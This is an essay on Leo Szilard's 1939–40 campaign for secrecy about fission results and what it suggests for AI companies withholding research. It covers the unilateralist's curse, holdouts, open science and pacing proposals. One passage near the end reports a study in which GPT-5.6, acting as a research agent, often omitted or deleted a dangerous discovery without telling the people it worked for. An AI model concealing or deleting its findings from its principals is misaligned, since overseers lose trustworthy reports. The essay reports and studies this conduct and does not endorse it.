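Each group discussed so far wanted something for itself. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a similar problem arises among people who care only about the common good. If any one of them can act alone, the person with the most favourable opinion of the action decides whether it happens. That person has probably overestimated its value, much as the winner of an auction has probably paid too much.

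Their model is simple. An action has a true value, which each person estimates with a random error, and each person acts if the estimate is above zero. Take an action that does harm, with a true value of −1, and errors with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action good. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*

where *N* is the number of people who could act. That comes to about 29% for two people, 50% for four and 82% for ten. Nobody in the model is biased or selfish. The average of their estimates gets better as the group grows, but the highest estimate, which decides the matter, gets worse.

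The model only partly fits the Paris group. It applies when publishing does more harm than good, and the harm the French paper actually did is uncertain and may have been small. The French thought a bomb was a remote prospect, but so did Fermi and Bohr. They differed from the physicists who had joined the campaign mainly in doubting that an agreement would hold. That could have been an honest misjudgement, so their refusal does not show that they put themselves first.

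One remedy is for each person to ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour of acting. If everyone else has considered it and decided against it, the lone supporter has probably made a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should therefore be, assuming that good and bad actions are equally common and errors are as large as the typical stakes. Someone deciding alone should act if they estimate the action's value to be above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse arises when people ignore their own fallibility, and that collective action alone does not produce it.

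Another remedy is for the group to vote and everyone to accept the result, as Fermi did in Washington in March 1939. But the result depends on who votes. The Columbia group would have voted for publication, while most of the laboratories that Szilard and his friends approached in April would probably have voted for silence, with Paris in the minority. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should have a vote, and ask whether it is fair to include someone who intends to go ahead regardless.

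### When one cautious member can block everyone

The same mathematics applies in reverse when a release needs everyone's consent, because any one person can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse myth, in which the goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so Baldr stayed in the underworld. A permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can likewise block a resolution alone. If five people can each veto a useful release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly doing so, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will block it.

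At Columbia in March 1939, Szilard was the only one in the group who wanted secrecy. A colleague who thought the danger imaginary could fairly have complained that a guest of the department was holding up two papers.

The scheme that Szilard and Weisskopf cabled to Paris would have made it easy for one member to block publication. They proposed to delay printing until it was "certain" that no harm would follow. A nervous member can nearly always find some doubt, and the scheme gave no one the power to overrule him.

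The same difficulty came up in 1946. According to APS News, Condon agreed that further delay in printing the withheld papers would do "actual harm" to research, but he still wanted Tate to check in every possible way first. The more people an editor consults, the more likely it is that someone will object.

### Whether a lone publisher would have suffered

Szilard argued that Joliot-Curie, the holdout, would eventually have to join because he would see none of the others' work while they could read his. A group that published alone would still get the credit but would lose access to its rivals' work.

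For this to work, the members would have to share their results quickly with each other and keep them from the outsider, and the outsider would have to know that it was missing something it wanted. The members would also have to hold out longer than the outsider, even though it would be getting credit while journal editors held the members' papers unpublished.

In April 1939 the French had little to lose by refusing to join. Columbia was the only other laboratory known to have a comparable result, and its rough estimate of two neutrons per fission was of little use to the French, who trusted their own figure of three to four. A year later the Americans had much more to offer. Fermi had measured how few neutrons graphite absorbs, and Szilard had worked out how to arrange uranium in it. Weart notes that the French were committed to heavy water and took this preference with them to Britain,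 and he thinks the graphite result could have led them to a different approach. The French did eventually lose something by being excluded, but they had no way of knowing it, so the loss could not persuade them to join.

Szilard never tested the argument. Fermi rejected it, Pegram decided to publish, and the Columbia papers were in print four weeks after Szilard first made the argument. No one presented it to Joliot-Curie either. The telegram of 31 March offered manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in France but did not mention that the Paris group would not receive them if it refused to cooperate. In his last appeal, Szilard even offered to let everyone publish.

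A threat to withhold future results would probably have failed in 1939 because it would have worked too slowly. The French submitted their figure for the neutrons released per fission within days of the telegram, and the threat could not have undone that. A year of pressure from Columbia might have protected later discoveries, but German physicists would have kept reading the French papers in the meantime.

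### How long a silence lasts

Even if every member of a group keeps quiet, a result stays secret only until someone outside finds it too. Badash and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to secrecy in early 1939, because scientists often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. The wait shortens quickly as more laboratories look. If one laboratory would take a year on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the first of three such laboratories working separately would find the result in four months on average.

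How long it takes other researchers to reach the same idea depends a great deal on what everyone already knows. By Ord's count, only two people thought of a neutron chain reaction in the years before the discovery of fission, and three more did within about a week of hearing about fission. According to Weart, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out for themselves between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor would run with a suitable moderator.

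More physicists may have known that fission releases neutrons than Szilard supposed. Bostrom and colleagues write that the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that fission released more neutrons than it used up. By their account, he at first resolved to tell nobody and assumed that others were doing similar experiments. If he did so early in the year, Weart was wrong to think that only Paris and Columbia were working on the question, and an agreement between those two groups would also have depended on Rotblat's silence, which neither had asked for.

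Other results stayed hidden much longer. In early 1940 Frisch and Peierls described their idea for a fast-neutron bomb in a secret memorandum to the British government instead of publishing it. Most physicists thought first of slow neutrons. Ord writes that the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British explained it, and that the Germans apparently never did. Only the Soviet programme definitely worked it out independently.

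This was arguably the most valuable result that anyone withheld, and keeping it secret required no campaign because two people in one city had the idea and nobody abroad was about to publish it. Szilard was trying to withhold a number that any well-equipped laboratory could measure once someone there thought to, which was much harder.

### The conditions of 1939 and 1940

The two attempts at secrecy took place about a year apart and involved many of the same people, but almost every condition that mattered had changed:

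| Condition | Spring 1939 | Summer 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that had to agree | Laboratories in four countries | American laboratories and editors; the warring countries were already silent |
| Trust | Cables from refugees, without the backing of Fermi, Bohr or a leading American; few participants knew who else had joined | Requests from a member of the National Academy to colleagues in his own country |
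| Control over journals | The *Physical Review* on board; two British journals expected to follow | Cooperation from American editors in general |
| Protection of priority | A date of receipt | The original date, a public acknowledgement and a promise of later publication |
| War | Widely expected | Under way, with France collapsing |
| How easily others could find the result | Neutron count: probably within months | Graphite: difficult, because impurities misled careful experimenters; plutonium: the idea within two months, the proof only with a powerful neutron source |

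So much changed between the two dates that comparing them cannot show which change made the difference. The autumn of 1939 provides some evidence, because physicists in the warring countries stopped publishing on fission without Szilard's scheme or anything like it, while those in the neutral United States continued. Being at war therefore seems to have been enough to stop a country's physicists from publishing, while those in a neutral country needed an arrangement such as Breit's.

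The holdout problem remained in 1940, however. Soviet physicists had not agreed to withhold anything and were still publishing, including their data on moderators. American secrecy could still work because the Soviets had not found the results that the Americans most wanted to protect. A few researchers can hold back a result when another group refuses to join, as long as the other group does not have it. That was not the case in April 1939, when the group that refused had a better-developed result than the group that wanted to wait.

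### The case for open science

Bohr objected to secrecy on principle. According to Ord, Bohr believed that the world's progress depended on science being completely open and above national disputes. Physicists in rival countries published their results, including those that counted against them, and strangers checked them. Bohr saw this as a small example of how nations might deal with each other. If physicists sorted their colleagues into safe and unsafe countries, they would give up that example when the world most needed it. Teller recalled him insisting that secrecy must never enter physics.

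Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality. It was also practical, because openness is how scientists find their mistakes. Fermi himself benefited from this in 1939. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he, Fermi and Anderson believed their experiment had shown that uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, until George Placzek visited and explained why they were wrong.

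Placzek was a friend and would have seen the manuscript under Szilard's scheme too, but a small circle has fewer people who might notice an error, and they tend to share the same assumptions. This same weakness made secrecy useful in wartime. Bothe had no published measurement of graphite to compare with his own, so he kept trusting a figure that was more than double the true value.

Secrecy can also keep a result from the people who most need it. In 1941 the British sent Washington a report that concluded a bomb was feasible. Briggs filed it away without showing it to the American scientists, and they learned of its contents only after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why nobody had answered. A spy sent Moscow a summary in September 1941, and Ord thinks the Soviets had it at about the same time as the American scientists, perhaps slightly earlier.

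Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, made this argument more generally in a September 1945 letter to President Truman, which Wellerstein quoted to Grace. Bush wrote that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. Russian spies would get much of the American work, while the Americans would get little in return. Secrecy would then slow American research more than Russian research.

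Supporters of openness can also cite the many valuable discoveries and disclosures made by people who defied their colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a rule against acting alone might not have improved matters in the past. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a little defiance may have been useful in earlier centuries because pressure to conform was strong. They think scientists now feel less of that pressure, since prizes reward originality and being first.

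These objections are strongest against permanent or general secrecy. Szilard asked only that a few laboratories keep one kind of measurement out of print for some months, while they continued their research and shared the results with each other. Openness also depends on other people being open. Once the German army had taken over the Uranium Club and classified its reports, the Americans would have been publishing for readers who shared nothing comparable in return. Bohr agreed to take part in 1939, despite his principles and his doubts that the plan would work.

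Bush's argument does not quite apply to 1939. He wrote after the war, about a long peacetime rivalry, and he distinguished scientific knowledge, which he wanted to share, from the construction and manufacture of bombs. In early 1939 there were no construction details to protect. The number of neutrons per fission was both an ordinary scientific fact and the best available evidence that a chain reaction was possible.

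Szilard and Breit had a weaker answer to the objection that secrecy would last. Wellerstein told Grace that secrecy grew in stages between 1939 and 1943. Individuals censored themselves, then the journals censored the whole community, then a civilian government agency took over, and finally the army did. The people who set up the early stages expected them to be temporary, and even the military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war. Breit had promised authors that their papers would appear eventually, and many did in 1946, but by then neither he nor the journals controlled the secrecy around the bomb.

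## What the case does and does not say about AI research

People worried about advanced AI have cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology and acted early to make it less dangerous. MIRI published Grace's study to check whether that story was true and held any lessons for AI. She credits him with several correct and important predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any before. His actions achieved less. The letter he and Einstein sent to Roosevelt led to the Briggs committee, but Grace doubts that the committee caused American work on the bomb to accelerate later.

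Szilard also predicted the outcome years before he knew the right mechanism, so precautions based on his 1934 patent would have kept the wrong results secret. Someone who correctly predicts what AI will eventually do may likewise be wrong about which research will lead to it.

Ord warns against expecting history to repeat itself. He compares the story of the bomb to another traveller's account of a nearby country, which can alert a reader to dangers but can't serve as a map. He thinks one of the most important secrets was that atomic weapons were feasible. A government had to commit money without knowing how much a bomb would take, and would lose all of it if the amount was too small. Suppose a project costs 10 and success is worth 40. Trying makes sense only if the chance of success is above 25%, so a government that puts the chance at 10% stays out. If it then learns that another country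 has succeeded, it will change its mind, even if it learns nothing about how. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima.

Ord also describes how an attempt to hide information drew attention to it. The first release of Smyth's official history contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans had meant to leave the sentence out and removed it from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and realised the problem was important.

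### Opposite lessons from the same physicists

In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, compares the Manhattan Project with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In both cases, talented and well-meaning Americans believed they were racing a totalitarian rival, but Germany decided against a large bomb project in 1942 and the Soviet Union decided against a missile build-up in 1958. Belfield concludes that the Americans mainly sped up dangerous developments on their own. He still thinks joining the bomb project between 1939 and 1942 was defensible, since nobody could know then what Germany would do.

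He advises people in AI to make sure they are really in a race and to be careful about secrecy. The two are connected, because secrecy makes it harder to tell what a rival is doing. Peierls could conclude that Germany had no crash programme only because German physicists were still publishing.

In *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses Szilard's campaign to argue that AI companies should guard their methods and models against Chinese espionage. He writes that the physicists imposed secrecy "just in time", which is too confident because German graphite was poor and Germany did little with the idea of plutonium. He argues more convincingly that a security measure that slows a company by 10% may hurt it against competitors, even if the country would gain from all of them adopting it. Joliot-Curie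 had a similar worry when he asked for an agreement that covered every laboratory.

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis emphasise how little the scientists controlled. According to *Linkpost*, Langosco's (2022) review of their study, they describe how Szilard and others failed to influence the use of the bomb on Japan and the later spread of nuclear weapons. The strong version of their thesis is that people can reliably affect a decision only if they make it themselves. Langosco is not fully convinced, but accepts that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in well.

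The secrecy of 1940 fits the strong version rather well. Physicists controlled their own publications, so Pegram could stop Fermi's graphite paper by visiting his office. They had no such authority over the bomb, which belonged to the army. Researchers at an AI company are closer to the physicists who worked on the bomb, since the company owns what they make and its executives decide whether to release it. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares these executives to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. She finds the nuclear analogy useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility, but thinks it is misleading AI policymakers in other ways.

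In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), the law professor Roberto Tallarita searches Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons its builders carried on, and finds that the builders sound much like AI developers today. Some thought that scientific discoveries were inevitable, and others that the enemy would build the bomb if they did not. James Chadwick, the British physicist who had discovered the neutron, recalled realising in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and said he had taken sleeping pills every night since. Tallarita thinks superintelligent AI will very probably be built, if it is feasible, for some of the same reasons.

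A development may be inevitable in the long run, but that doesn't tell us when it will happen. Physicists in several countries understood by 1941 that a bomb might be possible, but only one country had built one by 1945. Szilard wanted Germany to learn about fission neutrons later than everyone else, and never expected to keep them secret forever.

*GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested what AI models would do in Szilard's place. The models were told that they were autonomous research agents and had just verified a discovery, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. Each model had to write a progress report and knew that such reports often leaked to the military. The prompt did not say the discovery was dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of the trials it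 deleted the result without reporting it. Three other models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely deleted a finding, and always said so when they did.

The study presents Szilard's secret patent as the good example, although historians disagree about whether he wanted to hide the idea or interest the military in it. He also told the British government what he had found, while GPT-5.6 often didn't tell the people it was working for what it had found. If AI systems do more of the research, an agreement among laboratories to withhold results will depend partly on what those systems report.

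### What there is to keep secret

In 1939 the secret was one number that a small laboratory could measure. It made a chain reaction plausible and also helped anyone designing a reactor. No single secret in AI does both so cheaply. There are at least three different things that a company might withhold:

| What a company could withhold | Closest case from 1939–40 | What a rival needs in order to use it |
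|---|---|---|
| The knowledge that something works | Fission releases neutrons | Researchers and computers to find its own method |
| A training method | Szilard's lattice of uranium lumps in graphite | Enough computing power for the method to pay off |
| A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system | A finished reactor or bomb, which nobody had | Computers to run the model |

A company that sells its best AI model exposes it in two ways that had no equivalent for a neutron measurement. Every customer can see what the model does, so the company can't hide that it works. Rivals can also train their own systems on the model's answers, a technique called distillation, without knowing its weights or how the company trained it.

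Training methods are probably the closest equivalent to what Szilard wanted to protect. Sam McCandlish co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He attributes a large part of the recent gains in AI capability to better algorithms, according to a 2026 report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*. If he is right, a company that keeps its methods secret is protecting a major source of its progress.

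Aschenbrenner's figures allow a rough estimate of the advantage such a secret gives. In 2024 he estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of 3.2, each year. At that rate, two years of exclusive progress are equivalent to having ten times as much computing power, but three months are equivalent to having only about a third more, which a rival could make up by renting more computers.

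A method is also less useful to a rival with few computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help only a little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A small laboratory might test it and see almost no benefit. German physicists were in a similar position with plutonium, because they had the idea but no cyclotron to make enough of the material to study.

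Methods are in one respect harder to keep secret than weights, because an employee can remember a method and tell others, while a trained model is a large file that a company can lock up. Aschenbrenner thinks companies could still protect their methods, because only dozens of people need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Szilard's circle was about that size, but its members worked at different universities and several disliked secrecy.

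### How far behind the rivals are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how quickly others catch up by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a gap of about four months by two other measures.

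The gap does not show that a company's silence would delay a rival by three or four months. Raschka counts from the day a closed model went on sale, and he notes that companies may have reached the same score earlier with private models. If a company had finished its model three months before selling it, the rival would be six months behind. The gap also grows by a day for every day without a new open-weight release. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time since then.

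The leading companies were also revealing information during those months, because they were selling their models and rivals could see what was possible and learn from the answers. If a company kept a model entirely to itself, others would probably take longer to match it. But a rival might match a model's score with a different method or more computers, so a matching score doesn't show that the rival found the same method. The choice of test matters too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI, so comparing models from different years on a single set of benchmarks is misleading.

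Leading closed companies also compete with each other, and may be closer rivals than open-weight developers are. One method seems to have taken them longer to copy. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous author points out that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training about a year later, though many people credit its speedup to AI agents that help with programming. If nostalgebraist is right, a strong competitor needed a year even though it knew that the approach worked.

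A single method might therefore keep a company ahead of its competitors for a few months to a year, roughly as long as the neutron secret would probably have lasted in 1939. Aschenbrenner had expected American companies to be years ahead of China if they could protect their methods. The much smaller gap in 2026 could mean that the methods leaked or that Chinese researchers found them independently, and Raschka's comparison doesn't show which. But he puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon's researchers evidently did not learn the leading companies' methods just by working in the same country.

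### Holding back in late 2026

The leading AI companies do withhold some of their work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models are safe to release. Some want to keep future models inside the companies, and others question whether to train them at all. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan published charts in December that include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

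Keeping an AI model internal resembles Szilard's 1935 plan for physicists to work at full speed but share dangerous results only with each other. With AI, however, the circle is a single company, which can use the model to do more research. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Stix (2025) regard such private development as a serious threat to society. Szilard's critics worried that secrecy would deprive scientists of their colleagues' criticism, and secrecy about AI may also keep the public and the government from knowing that a powerful system exists.

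In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way for companies to slow down together. He began by publishing OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which companies usually keep secret. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and that each company not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

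Pachocki and Kaplan published a loss figure to help rivals agree on when to stop, whereas Szilard had asked physicists to hide a number so that rivals would not advance. Publishing the figure carried little risk because it shows a company's progress without revealing its methods. Their milestone also improves on the telegram of 31 March 1939, which left open who would decide when the danger had passed. But a company could stay within a limit on pretraining loss and still make its models more capable in the later stage of training, which that loss does not measure.

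Kaplan had been less willing to act alone. The unsigned essay *The AI Race* reports that Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. It quotes Kaplan as saying earlier in 2026 that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is assurance-game reasoning, and it is close to what Wigner wrote to Dirac in 1939 about American physicists who held back alone.

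Published scenarios and plans in which a few people choose to slow down make different assumptions about the rival. In *Situational Awareness*, the rival steals what it can and keeps racing, so the leader has time for safety only if it has protected a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two. Plan A, a proposed international framework described in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), assumes that monitors can watch every computing cluster large enough to matter, so even publishing the algorithms would be safe. Neither assumption fits 1939. The group that refused to hold back was friendly, stole nothing and said openly what it would do. The cautious group gave up within days because most of its members saw no point in being silent alone. Germany, the rival Szilard feared, started a programme but never made the all-out effort he expected. Someone planning a slowdown should therefore also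 ask what happens if an ally declines to join, and whether the others would continue the slowdown without that ally.

### Companies, computers and no declared war

AI companies' incentives are partly the reverse of those physicists had in 1939. Physicists made a sacrifice by staying silent, but AI companies profit from keeping their methods secret and need no persuading to do so. The cleverest part of Szilard's scheme was protecting physicists' priority by recording the date each paper was received, but losing priority is mostly not a problem for AI companies. They lose money when they withhold a finished model from customers, and a recorded date would not compensate them for that.

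It is also harder to check whether an AI company is keeping its word than it was with the physicists. Anyone who broke the physicists' silence would have done so in print, where the others could read it, but a company that agreed not to train a more capable model could train one in private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI companies and announces a plan to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. The rule is also harder to write. Szilard could name the measurements he wanted kept out of print, but a slowdown has to distinguish research that makes AI more capable from other work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather restrict some harmless work by mistake than let a company evade the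 limit by relabeling its research, though such mistakes would do much more harm than wrongly delaying a few physics papers would have.

Computing power is the one thing that might make AI easier to control than fission research was in 1939. Radium and uranium oxide fitted on a laboratory bench, while the largest AI models need buildings full of expensive chips. But McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). With 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁶. McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵, which the same chips would reach in under 12 days.

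backslashN worries that this undermines Plan A, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models, or may be able to already. Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, replied that McCandlish was speaking of most of the models and that the strongest may have used more. Either way, better algorithms reduce the computing power a rival needs, so an agreement that relies on watching computers also has to worry about which methods become public.

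There are also many more groups to persuade. In March 1939 two teams had counted fission neutrons, and Szilard's friends needed promises from perhaps a dozen people. In 2026 several American and Chinese companies, each with investors and a large staff, train advanced models, and anyone can download some of them. Gibbons quotes two other experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose system that people can keep improving. A reader of *Nature* in 1939 still needed a government and an industry to build a bomb, but someone who downloads a model can use it at once, and its developers can't take it back.

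After war broke out in September 1939, French and British physicists stopped publishing their fission results without any agreement between them, and the fall of France made the Americans willing to follow. As Ord points out, AI companies are not working on the brink of total war. That may spare them the kind of arms race that produced the bomb, but it also means they have to find a reason to trust each other while still competing for customers.
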